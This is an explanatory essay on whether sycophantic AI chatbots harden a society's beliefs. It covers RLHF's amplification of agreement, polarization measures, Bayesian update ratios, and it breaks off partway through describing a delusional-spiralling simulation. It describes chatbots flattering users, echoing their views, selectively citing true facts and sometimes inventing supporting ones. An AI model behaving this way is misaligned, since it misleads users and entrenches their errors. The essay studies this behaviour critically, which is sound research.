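# Whether agreeable AI chatbots harden the beliefs of a whole society

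## Background: agreeable chatbots and the argument from one user to a society

In research on artificial intelligence, sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or favour the view of its user more than the evidence warrants. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that companies train on vast amounts of human writing to generate text. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and that people ask such systems medical, legal and financial questions, among others. Because so many people consult chatbots that lean towards what each user already thinks, these systems could in principle make a whole society surer of its opinions and slower to revise them, but researchers disagree about whether they do.

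### What counts as sycophancy

In everyday English, a sycophant is someone who flatters powerful people for personal gain. The dictionary definitions that *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects all mention insincerity or gain. Researchers who study chatbots mostly set motive aside and examine whether the reply takes the user's side more than it should.

Suppose a town plans to close its high street to cars. A resident tells a chatbot that the plan will ruin the shops and asks whether she is right. The chatbot replies that her concern is well founded, since many small shops depend on passing trade. Her neighbour then tells the chatbot that the plan will rescue the shops. It agrees with him too, and says he has noticed what the critics miss, since people on foot linger and look in windows.

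Neither reply looks wrong by itself, but together they show sycophancy, because the plan cannot both ruin the shops and rescue them. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) applies the same test to personal quarrels, where a model that backs whichever party is asking must be making inconsistent moral judgments. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which a chatbot will probably affirm a user's hunch whether the user asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter.

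A chatbot is not at fault for agreeing with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses "sycophancy" only for agreement where the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. By contrast, a study by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, described in Iyer's *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (2025), counts both "progressive" sycophancy, in which a user's objection moves the chatbot to the correct answer, and "regressive" sycophancy, in which it moves the chatbot to a wrong one. An overall rate that combines the two includes a good deal of agreement that misled nobody.

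Sycophancy also covers several behaviours that can occur separately. The simplest is agreeing with a user about facts. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, give the example of an assistant that correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user doubted the answer and asked if it was sure, the assistant apologized and named India. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines the behaviour as echoing a user's claim that contradicts the answer the model would otherwise have given. This definition suits questions with a known answer better than questions without one, such as those about the high street.

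A chatbot can also validate a user's conduct, assuring them that they were right to act or feel as they did. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark by Myra Cheng and colleagues, groups this under "social sycophancy", together with comfort that contains no criticism and acceptance of the user's framing. Acceptance of framing is easy to overlook. For example, someone who has nearly been hit by a car might ask how to become more fearless. A reply full of tips accepts the premise that they should be less afraid, while a better one might point out that fear near traffic is reasonable and protective.

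Flattery means praising the user or the user's work more than either deserves. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, distinguish it from agreement because a model can disagree with a user while praising them lavishly, or agree without praising them at all. They also distinguish it from sympathy, since "I understand why you feel that way" doesn't evaluate anything, whereas "That is a brilliant insight" does. Their measure counts only the amount by which the praise in a reply exceeds what the contribution warrants. The warranted amount depends partly on who made the contribution, so praise for simple arithmetic may be appropriate for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer.

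The hardest behaviour to detect is the one-sided selection of true facts. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a "factual" sycophant that never states a falsehood but picks, from the true things it could mention, the one that best supports the user. If one headline reports that a study found no link between vaccines and autism and another reports a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot, a user who voices doubts about vaccines hears only about the allergic reaction, and a fact-checker would find no error in the reply. Both replies about the high street could be selective in this way.

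Researchers have measured all of these behaviors as "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that variously defined it as agreeing with false claims, taking a user's side in a personal conflict, supporting existing political views, or failing to question how a user frames a request for advice. A finding about one of these may not apply to the others. Agreement on facts and politics and the selective use of true facts matter most directly for a society's beliefs. Validation of conduct matters mainly for private quarrels, though the habit of being told one is right could conceivably spread beyond them.

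### How training on approval produces it

A language model fresh from its training on human writing can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Companies therefore train it further, commonly by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps:

1. People known as raters read a user's message with two possible replies and choose the reply they prefer.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns from thousands of these choices to give any reply a score, so that the replies people tend to prefer score higher.
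3. The company adjusts the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring replies more often.

If raters prefer replies that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the last step trains the chatbot to agree. Earlier writers had suspected this, and Sharma and colleagues, who worked with the AI company Anthropic, looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset that Anthropic had collected for training. They had a language model describe each pair by 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and calculated which features predicted the raters' choices. A match with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful replies.

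A small lean can grow into a large tendency, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically. In the standard model of the ratings, the probability that raters prefer reply $y$ to reply $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

Training then reweights the replies that the original model would have given. If $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the original probability of a reply, its probability after ideal training is proportional to

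$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\beta$ stands for how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Take a user who states something false. Let raters choose the agreeing reply over the correcting one 60 per cent of the time, and let the original model agree in 30 per cent of its replies. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that all agreeing replies score alike and all correcting replies score alike.) A 60–40 split corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1, so each unit of $\beta$ multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. At $\beta = 1$ the trained model agrees 39 per cent of the time. At $\beta = 5$ it agrees 76 per cent of the time, although the raters' preference has not changed.

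The same mathematics implies that where raters favour correction, more training on their ratings makes the model correct people more. To examine how often each case arises, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer and used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, and correction scored higher for the majority. When the researchers then selected replies by score, more selection raised sycophancy on the questions where agreement had the higher score and lowered it on the others. Sharma and colleagues had already seen mixed effects in a 2023 Anthropic model, with some forms of sycophancy growing during approval training. Sycophancy was also present before this stage began, which suggests that earlier stages contribute to it.

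More recent work gives further reason to doubt that raters strongly prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, analysed three large sets of human ratings, including the Anthropic one, and found only a modest preference for the more validating reply. In the Anthropic data, raters chose it in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9 per cent, with the rest tied. In a set from annotators in five countries, raters chose the two almost equally often. The preference was often strongest where the user was right. A model trained on such data could still overgeneralise and learn to agree with users whether or not they are right.

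Bhattacharjee and colleagues identify two more sources of sycophancy. The first is the written criteria used to rate replies. Companies increasingly have another language model apply these criteria, which can reward agreement by accident. When the researchers had a model write criteria for "social harmony", the criteria favoured replies that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong. Training a small model on criteria of this kind made it slightly more sycophantic than training it on their opposites, though the researchers had picked values likely to have that effect. The second source is personalization. Placing a short profile of the user just before the question made all 14 models they tested agree inappropriately more often, by 7 percentage points on average. The profiles were synthetic, so the figure does not describe real use, but it suggests that a chatbot's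 memory of its user adds sycophancy that better ratings alone would not remove.

### A bias with no doctrine

Sycophancy does not require anyone with a message to spread, unlike the mass persuasion people usually worry about. As Shapira and colleagues point out, the raters' bias favours whatever stance the user has signalled, not a particular side of a debate. It can therefore favour opposite stances at once, and a company cannot remove it merely by balancing the two sides of an issue in its training data. The chatbot simulated by Chandra and colleagues likewise has no goal of convincing anyone. It validates each statement the user makes, and any confidence the user gains comes from the exchange itself.

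Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, argue that language models have no stable political identity or party loyalty and tend to reinforce the position they are replying to, whether liberal or conservative. However, several earlier studies they review found a left-leaning tilt in ChatGPT's output. A chatbot can have both a tilt, which would push all users the same way, and a sycophantic tendency to repeat each user's own view back to them.

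Search engines already do something similar. Batista and Griffiths note that people who suspect caffeine is harmful tend to search for its risks, and get pages about risks. But a search engine can only return pages that already exist, while a language model writes new text to fit the question. A chatbot can also become agreeable without anyone intending it, because raters choose the replies that seem better to them and the company trains for satisfied users. This is roughly how OpenAI came to release the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

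Conlon and Schwardmann describe the worry as being about a "scalable, individualized source of confirmatory feedback". It is widespread among specialists. When they asked 249 researchers to predict how AI advice would affect a set of decisions, 82 per cent expected it to push people with opposite initial leanings further apart. These predictions still need an argument to support them.

### The argument in five premises

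The route from one flattered user to a hardened society has five premises:

1. Chatbots validate their users beyond what the evidence warrants.
2. Such validation hardens the individual, who afterwards changes their mind less in response to evidence that ought to change it.
3. Ordinary chatbots, as companies supply them, have this effect on balance, compared with what people would otherwise do.
4. The effect lasts, builds up and reaches enough people to matter.
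5. The effect survives contact with other people and other sources.

If all five premises hold, a society's beliefs harden, but each premise can fail separately. Premise 1 would fail if chatbots agreed with people mainly when people were right, so the distinction between deserved and undeserved agreement matters. Premise 2 would fail if users enjoyed the validation but still reconsidered their beliefs as readily as before, or if they discounted praise from a machine that seems to praise everyone.

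Premise 3 is the easiest to overlook. An experimenter can measure the effect of agreement relative to challenge by instructing one chatbot to support people's views and another to challenge them, then comparing the two groups. To measure the effect of an ordinary chatbot relative to having no chatbot, the experimenter also needs a group that doesn't talk to one. An ordinary chatbot might mostly agree with users and still mention a consideration they had never thought of. The effect also depends on what people would do without the chatbot, which may be reading a balanced newspaper or talking to a friend who shares all their opinions.

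Premise 4 makes claims about duration, accumulation and reach, and it fails if any of them is false. A change of mind that fades within days leaves little for the next conversation to build on, and a lasting change in a few heavy users may not show up in a population. As for premise 5, the two residents of the high street may meet at the bus stop or read the council's published traffic count. Other people could weaken the added certainty or spread it.

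The conclusion depends on every premise, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each of the five premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion has a chance of about 33 per cent. Even if the conclusion is false, chatbots could still harm individuals, since premises 1 and 2 could be enough for that. The premises may also hold only for some people and some subjects, in which case the argument supports a narrower claim, that beliefs harden within particular groups or on particular questions.

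## What it would mean for a society's beliefs to harden

People who worry that chatbots will harden a society's beliefs may have different changes in mind. People could become surer of opinions they already hold, or adopt more extreme ones. Opposing camps could drift apart in opinion, come to dislike each other more, or stop agreeing on basic facts. People could also become slower to change their minds when new evidence arrives, which is hardening, or entrenchment, in the strict sense. Any of these can happen without the others, so each needs its own measure.

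| Change | Measure |
|---|---|
| Higher certainty, opinions unchanged | Average rating of how sure people are |
| More extreme opinions | Average distance from the midpoint of the scale |
| Wider gap between camps (polarization) | Difference between the camps' average opinions, or the standard deviation of all opinions |
| More dislike between camps (affective polarization) | Questionnaire about the other camp |
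| Slower response to new evidence (entrenchment) | Update ratio: the change of mind observed, divided by the change the evidence warrants |
| Camps that no longer share facts | Difference between the camps' average beliefs about checkable statements |

The measures matter because impressions of polarization can be wrong. In *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996) examined about 20 years of American surveys at a time when many commentators assumed that division was growing. They found little evidence that it was, except in attitudes to abortion and between Democrats and Republicans. They also distinguished polarization, which is the extent of disagreement, from how rudely people express that disagreement.

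Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Polarization*, distinguish nine senses of polarization, including the distance between the two most extreme people, the distance between groups, and the amount of agreement inside each group. They argue that for any two of these, one can rise while the other stays the same or falls. They compute all nine from people's positions on a scale of opinion, so none measures how sure people are of their opinions.

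Dislike between camps has to be measured with separate questions. *A New Measure of Affective Polarization* (Campos and Federico, 2025) uses nine questionnaire items to cover three components: seeing opponents as alien ("othering"), aversion to them, and treating the dispute as a moral one. These components correlate differently with outcomes such as political violence, so a single score for dislike may not show which component has changed.

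### Ten residents and an average that stays still

Suppose ten residents rate the plan to close the high street to cars from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour). Five are at +1 and five at −1. The table shows how different kinds of influence change the usual measures, first for this town and then for one where all ten residents start at +1.

| Situation | Average opinion | Average extremity | Gap between camps | Standard deviation |
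|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at +1, five at −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All ten become surer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All ten move outward by 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| All ten move towards +3 by 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All ten at +1 | 1 | 1 | no camps | 0 |
| All ten then move outward by 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | no camps | 0 |

If the ten residents only become more certain, nothing in the table changes, although they may now be much harder to persuade. If each camp moves 0.5 further from zero, the gap between them widens from 2 to 3, but the average opinion stays at 0 because the camps move equally in opposite directions. If all ten residents start at +1, the same shift makes their consensus more extreme without polarizing them.

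Validation pushes people further in the direction they already lean, so it can spread opinions apart and make people more certain without changing the average. A chatbot with a political tilt would instead shift the average without changing the gap between the two sides. Polls that report averages are therefore fairly good at detecting a tilt but poor at detecting sycophancy. The percentage of residents in favour of the plan doesn't reveal sycophancy either, because it stays at 50 as both sides move further apart.

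Theorists call such a change a mean-preserving spread. *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025) treats polarization as the disappearance of the centre, and finds that when two populations have the same average, the more polarized one is a mean-preserving spread of the other. The opposing shifts cancel exactly only when the camps are the same size. If seven residents start at +1 and three at −1, and each moves outward by 0.5, the average rises by only 0.2, from 0.4 to 0.6.

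Pollsters could easily close this gap by publishing the spread of answers alongside the average and asking people how sure they are. Both sides can become more certain at once, and average certainty would then rise rather than cancel out. Counting extreme answers is not a substitute for measuring spread because, as DiMaggio and colleagues note, such a count can't distinguish two opposed camps from a consensus at one end of the scale.

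Researchers also have to decide who belongs to which camp. If one resident changes his mind and moves from −1 to +1, a researcher who sorts people by where they stand now still finds a gap of 2. If she keeps the original camps, the average of his old camp rises to −0.6 and the gap falls to 1.6, which captures the change of mind. Conlon and Schwardmann took the second approach in their experiment, asking participants which way they leaned before any conversation and then comparing the two groups' final choices. National surveys often have no such starting point. *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to find groups of like-minded citizens in the survey answers themselves, then measures how far apart the groups are, how closely the members of each group agree, and how similar the groups are in size.

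A further choice is how much weight to give a few people who become extreme. Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, define polarization as the least total movement that would bring everyone to one opinion. In its simplest form, the measure is

$$\min_{y} \sum_{x} n(x)\,|x-y|$$

where $n(x)$ is the number of people at opinion $x$ and $y$ is the point of consensus. For the ten residents it comes to 10 points before the outward push and 15 after it. It is 0 for any consensus, however extreme.

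Some versions of the measure penalize long moves more heavily or give large groups extra weight, and these can disagree. In one of their examples, opinions run from 0 to 1, with 40 people at 0.25 and 60 at 0.75, and one of the 60 then moves to the extreme at 1. If distances are squared and people count equally, polarization rises from 6.0 to about 6.2. If group sizes are squared as well, it falls from about 277 to 274, because the large group has lost a member and a group of one counts for very little. So if chatbots radicalized only a handful of heavy users, one reasonable measure could go up while another went down. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical models of opinion, expresses doubt that any single number for polarization suits every purpose. Researchers who choose their measure after seeing the data could probably find one that supports either conclusion.

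All of this concerns a single issue, but political conflict usually involves many. DiMaggio and colleagues describe an imaginary world in which everyone takes an extreme position on every issue but picks a side on each by flipping a coin. Every issue would be as polarized as possible, but they expect gridlock rather than civil strife, because people who opposed each other on one issue would often be allies on the next. So they also measure how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinions on others.

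A chatbot that agreed with each opinion as it came up would push people toward more extreme views without linking their opinions on different issues, which resembles the coin-flipping world. A chatbot that remembered its user's politics might link those opinions as well as strengthen them, if it inferred from the user's party what they would like to hear on an unfamiliar issue.

### The update ratio

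None of the measures so far captures how people respond to new evidence. For that, one can divide the change of mind a person makes by the change the evidence warrants:

$$\text{update ratio} = \frac{\text{new belief} - \text{old belief}}{\text{warranted belief} - \text{old belief}}$$

An update ratio of 1 means that the person moved exactly as far as they should have, 0 means that they did not move, and a negative ratio means that they moved the wrong way. The warranted belief comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The update ratio also appears in a model that Bervoets, Faure and Renou trace to work by Phillips and Edwards in 1966. In that model, a person's new belief is a weighted average of their old belief and the Bayesian one, and the update ratio is the weight on the Bayesian belief.

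Suppose a resident thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that closing the street will raise the shops' takings. The council runs a trial closure, and its results are four times as likely if the plan raises takings as if it does not. By Bayes' rule, her odds should rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50 per cent. If she moves only to 35 per cent, she has moved 15 of the 30 points she should have, so her update ratio is 0.5. Suppose instead that she had first spent a month talking to an agreeable chatbot, still put the chance at 20 per cent, and then moved only to 26 per cent after the trial. Her ratio would be 0.2. Her belief would have hardened, even though it was the same before the trial in both cases.

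However, the ratio measures only how people respond to evidence, so it does not capture any change in their starting belief caused by agreement that carries no information. Suppose the chatbot instead lowers her belief to 10 per cent and leaves her reasoning intact. The trial results then warrant a rise to about 31 per cent, and she makes it in full. Her ratio is 1, yet she still expects the plan to fail. Without the chatbot, the same response to the results would have left her undecided. A study therefore needs a comparison group that sees the same evidence without the validation, and researchers should compare the two groups' final beliefs as well as their ratios.

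In *Learning Together Slowly*, Hill (2017) measured something very close to this ratio. He asked 990 American adults how likely various political statements were to be true, such as that household income had fallen by more than 4 per cent in Barack Obama's first term. After each answer, a computer showed them a signal, "true" or "false", which they knew was right three times out of four on average. They could earn more money by reporting their beliefs accurately. Because they knew how reliable the signals were, Hill could calculate how far each one should have moved their beliefs.

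On average, a signal moved people 73 per cent as far as Bayes' rule required. Signals that agreed with a person's initial view moved them 106 per cent as far, which is statistically indistinguishable from a perfect response, while signals that disagreed moved them only 59 per cent as far. So an update ratio below 1 is normal, and finding one among chatbot users would not show that chatbots had caused it. Evidence of hardening would be a lower ratio than the same people would have had without chatbots, especially in response to unwelcome evidence. An overall average might miss this, because a stronger response to welcome evidence could offset a weaker response to unwelcome evidence.

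Ratios from different studies are also hard to compare. On the household income statement, the average belief in Hill's experiment rose from 57.8 to 73.5 per cent after four signals, while Bayes' rule would have taken it to 92.5. In percentage points, the actual rise was 0.45 of the Bayesian one. The figure of 73 per cent is higher because it isolates the effect of each new signal, measured in log odds. Hill's estimates suggest that people also lost part of their earlier belief between rounds, which reduced the total change. Other methods avoid asking for probabilities. In *How much do we learn?*, Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025) infer both a general and a one-sided reluctance to update from people's choices.

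Who is in the sample also matters. *Bayesian or biased?*, a study of political beliefs, found that people who think more analytically end up closer to the Bayesian benchmark. If such people use chatbots more or less than others do, a simple comparison of users with non-users would mix the chatbot's effect with a difference that already existed.

Outside an experiment, people rarely know how reliable a piece of evidence is, and they can reasonably disagree about it. For a question that depends on values, such as whether quiet streets are worth longer drives, there may be no warranted change to divide by. Measuring the gap between camps instead can mislead, because a gap that widens after both sides see the same evidence may not be a sign of hardening. Benoît and Dubra (2019) argue in *When do populations polarize?* that unbiased Bayesian reasoners will often move apart too in the kind of experiment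 where researchers have found such widening.

Hill's data also show how to measure whether camps share facts. Before seeing any signals, Republicans gave the household income statement a 63.0 per cent chance of being true and Democrats 49.9 per cent, a gap of about 13 points. After four signals the gap was about 3 points, and the party gap narrowed on all six political statements he used. It narrowed even though people responded less to unwelcome signals. A moderate bias therefore does not stop opposing camps from converging when both see the same fairly reliable evidence, but it might well stop them if each camp's chatbot selected different evidence.

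### Hard cases

A person's belief can harden even if it is correct. Suppose a resident correctly believes that the plan will help the shops, and her chatbot agrees. If it gives her good evidence, her confidence should rise. If it would have praised any belief she brought, she may become more accurate but less responsive to evidence. The update ratio can distinguish these cases because it can be measured with evidence that happens to count against a true belief. For example, one disappointing month of sales should make her slightly less sure, even if the plan eventually succeeds.

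For the same reason, rising confidence alone does not show hardening. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to an ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence in their decisions by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, and raised their accuracy by 0.12. People who know more have reason to be more confident, so confidence should be compared with accuracy. On tasks that depended on personal preference, confidence rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Those tasks had no correct answer, so the increase could reflect better decisions or mere reassurance.

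Measures of polarization can even count an improvement as a deterioration. Suppose nine residents are at +1 and one, who happens to be right, is at −2. Left alone, he would give in to his neighbours, but a chatbot encourages him to hold out. Opinion in the town stays more spread out than it would have been, but the town keeps the only person who could correct it. In the simplest version of the measure by Aranda and colleagues, the consensus that requires the least total change of opinion is the one where he moves to his neighbours' position, whoever is right. If he starts to win people over, the town will look even more polarized. In one of the senses Bramson and colleagues describe, polarization grows when a group with extremist views expands from 1 per cent of a population to a third.

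Whether the dissenter has hardened depends on how strong his neighbours' disagreement is as evidence. The nine neighbours' agreement should move him somewhat if they examined the plan independently, but much less if they copied one another. A sycophantic chatbot would not help him tell these cases apart, because it would encourage him just as warmly if he were mistaken as if he were right.

The opposite danger is that a whole population settles on the same mistake. In *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, Rodrigo (2025) simulated communities of 500 people whose opinions began at random points between 0 and 1, while the truth was 0.8. The simulated people could not observe the truth, but they could all consult an AI that reported the community's average opinion. When they always gave its answer some weight, everyone converged on 0.5. The standard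 deviation fell to 0, the best possible score for polarization, but the average distance from the truth was 0.3, compared with about 0.34 for opinions scattered evenly across the range. A researcher who measured only polarization would therefore report a success. Rodrigo's AI averages opinions and does not flatter anyone, so the simulation is no evidence about sycophancy. To detect hardening around a shared error, researchers would have to measure how far people's beliefs are from the truth where it is known, and how far those beliefs move when people see good evidence against them.

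## How agreement that carries no information can make people more certain

The second premise of the argument is that validation makes people more certain of what they already believe. Batista and Griffiths show that this can happen without vanity or wishful thinking, the obvious explanations. In their analysis, a user who reasons perfectly becomes surer of a mistaken idea only because she is wrong about where the chatbot's examples come from.

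### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

The user in this analysis is choosing between several hypotheses about the world. She gives each hypothesis $h$ a probability $p(h)$ based on what she has already seen. She then picks one, $h^*$, and tells the chatbot about it, hoping to get more evidence.

An unbiased chatbot ignores $h^*$ and draws its examples from the world. By Bayes' rule, each example $d_i$ multiplies her belief in $h$ by the probability of seeing that example if $h$ were true. After $n$ examples, her belief in logarithms is

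$$\log p(h \mid d_1,\dots,d_n) = \log p(h) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(d_i \mid h) + \text{constant}$$

Her starting belief is a single term in the sum, and every example adds another, so the evidence eventually outweighs that belief. In the long run, the sum is highest for the hypothesis that best predicts what the world produces. If the truth is among her hypotheses, she approaches certainty about it.

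A sycophantic chatbot instead draws examples from $p(d \mid h^*)$, the distribution one would expect if the user's guess, $h^*$, were right. The user doesn't know this and applies the same formula. The sum now ends up highest for $h^*$, so she approaches certainty about the hypothesis she happened to name, although the conversation has given her no information about the world.

One might expect this to shift the beliefs of a whole population. Batista and Griffiths prove that on average it does not, provided that users name each hypothesis as often as they believe it, so that 60 per cent of them name a hypothesis they all consider 60 per cent likely. To get the average belief in $h$ after one example, take the belief that each possible example would produce and weight it by how often users see that example:

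$$\sum_{d} \underbrace{\frac{p(d \mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(d \mid h')\,p(h')}}_{\text{belief after seeing } d} \times \underbrace{\sum_{h^*} p(d \mid h^*)\,p(h^*)}_{\text{how often users see } d} = \sum_{d} p(d \mid h)\,p(h) = p(h)$$

The denominator of the fraction is how often a user expects to see $d$, given her beliefs, and the second factor is how often users actually see it. These are equal because the chatbot builds its examples from the users' own beliefs, so they cancel and leave the starting belief $p(h)$. The same holds for every later round.

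A small example shows how the average belief can stay the same while individual beliefs change a lot. (The numbers are the author's own and do not come from Batista and Griffiths.) Suppose everyone in the town gives a probability of 0.6 to hypothesis A, that closing the high street will help the shops, and 0.4 to hypothesis B, that it will hurt them. The evidence consists of reports from other towns, and each report has a 0.8 probability of supporting whichever hypothesis is true. Every resident names a hypothesis, and the chatbot supplies five reports drawn as if that hypothesis were true. Four support it and one does not, which is the most likely result.

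Each report supporting A multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the contrary report divides them by 4, so the five together multiply the odds by 4³, or 64. A resident who named A started at odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of A and ends at 96 to 1. One who named B started at odds of 2 to 3 in favour of A and ends at about 43 to 1.

| | Belief in A before | Belief in A after |
|---|---|---|
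| Residents who named A | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Residents who named B | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Town average, if 60 per cent named A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Town average, if everyone named A | 0.60 | 0.99 |

If residents name the hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, the average belief barely changes, from 0.6 to 0.603. (It would stay at exactly 0.6 if the number of supporting reports varied by chance from one resident to the next.) But the residents, who all agreed at first, are now split into two camps, each nearly certain of the opposite hypothesis, and the standard deviation of belief has risen from 0 to about 0.47.

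If every resident instead names the hypothesis they think more likely, they all name A, and the whole town moves to 0.99 confidence in A without learning anything about the shops. So the same chatbot could split a population or unite it around a guess, depending on how people choose what to say to it. Real people probably fall somewhere in between.

A resident who named A cannot tell from the reports which kind of chatbot she has. If A is true, an unbiased chatbot would most likely also have given her four reports for A and one for B. She would see the difference only if she asked again and named B, or talked to a neighbour who had named B. An unbiased chatbot would still show mostly reports for A to someone who named B.

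Her extra certainty also makes it harder for real evidence to change her mind later. One genuine report against A would have lowered her belief from 0.6 to 0.27, but it lowers it from 0.99 only to 0.96. She now needs four such reports in a row before she considers A less likely than not. She would look stubborn to an observer, even though her update ratio is still 1.

### A guessing game with even numbers

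Batista and Griffiths tested their account with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. In the original, people had to discover the rule behind the triple 2-4-6. They tended to guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and to test the guess with triples that fitted it, such as 8-10-12. The rule was "increasing numbers", so these tests kept succeeding, and people took this as support for a guess that was too narrow.

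In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. The researchers recruited 557 people online, showed them 2-4-6, and asked them to guess the rule and rate how likely they were to be right, from 0 to 100. A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then showed each participant another triple, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The researchers assigned participants to five versions of the chatbot.

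| Chatbot | How it chose triples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even triples, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To fit the rule but break the guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction about triples, but told to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit both the rule and the guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary | No instruction beyond running the game | 5.9% |

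The confirming chatbot's triples all obeyed the true rule, but they misled people because of how the chatbot selected them. A triple of even numbers drawn at random would be unlikely to go up by twos, so a person who sees one that does, and assumes it was drawn at random, has good reason to become more certain that the numbers must go up by two. But if the chatbot picked the triple because it matched her guess, she has learned nothing from it.

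Confidence changed as the theory predicts. Between the first and third rounds, average confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 with the ordinary one, but fell by 20.6 with the disconfirming chatbot and 56.8 with the random one. Even among participants who never found the rule, the confirming chatbot raised confidence by 10.5 points. Batista and Griffiths conclude that an ordinary chatbot behaves much like one instructed to confirm people's guesses.

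The rise of 5.4 points is small, however, and most of the difference between the groups comes from the random and disconfirming chatbots lowering confidence. In this game, the ordinary chatbot mainly kept people from having doubts they should have had, which could matter as much over time as creating new certainty.

Some of the comparisons are also weaker than the table suggests. The researchers had predicted that confirming triples would lead to fewer discoveries than disconfirming ones, but the difference of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The ordinary chatbot did significantly worse than the disconfirming one only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The statistical evidence is much stronger for the gap of about 24 points between the ordinary and random chatbots, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. They also tested whether the ordinary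 and confirming chatbots were equivalent, but would have counted a difference of up to 11.9 points as equivalent, which is a wide margin when the discovery rates are 5.9 and 8.4 per cent.

The random chatbot outperformed even the one designed to disconfirm people's guesses, because the disconfirming chatbot's triples also depended on the guess. If someone guesses "goes up by two", 2-8-14 rules that out but still rises in equal steps, so another narrow guess, "goes up in equal steps", remains possible. Random triples rule out such guesses sooner.

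Participants also dropped out unevenly. In the random group, 16.1 per cent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the confirming group. If those who dropped out were the most confused, the results overstate how much the random chatbot helped. This probably doesn't explain the main result. Even if a sixth of the random group were missing from the count of discoveries and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25 per cent, four times the rate among people who used the ordinary chatbot.

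Nobody in the experiment worked alone, which leaves a larger gap in the evidence for the third premise, the comparison of chatbots with what people would otherwise do. Wason's participants misled themselves by choosing triples that fit their own guesses. People working alone might have done no better than those with the ordinary chatbot, in which case the chatbot only failed to correct a habit they already had. The stakes were also low, as the game took about five minutes and nobody had a political or personal attachment to a rule about numbers.

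Praise alone does not seem to have caused the harm, since participants with the agreeable chatbot found the rule at least as often as those with the ordinary one. This fits the theory, which attributes the harm to examples, and a finding from experiments on political opinion that one-sided facts make people's views more extreme.

### One hundred rounds with a sycophantic chatbot

In Batista and Griffiths's analysis, the sycophantic chatbot never gives the user any new information about the world. Chandra and colleagues ask what happens when it is sycophantic only some of the time. They started from reports of people becoming sure of outlandish things during long conversations with chatbots, which they call delusional spiralling. One of these people was Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. So far,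 such cases show little about why this happens or how often. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, describe the clinical evidence as media reports, individual case reports and early observational data.

The simulation concerns a single yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current belief.
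2. The chatbot looks up two new facts. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability $\pi$, the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever most supports the opinion she has just stated, and invents it if necessary. Otherwise it chooses one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot always chooses at random and reports truthfully.

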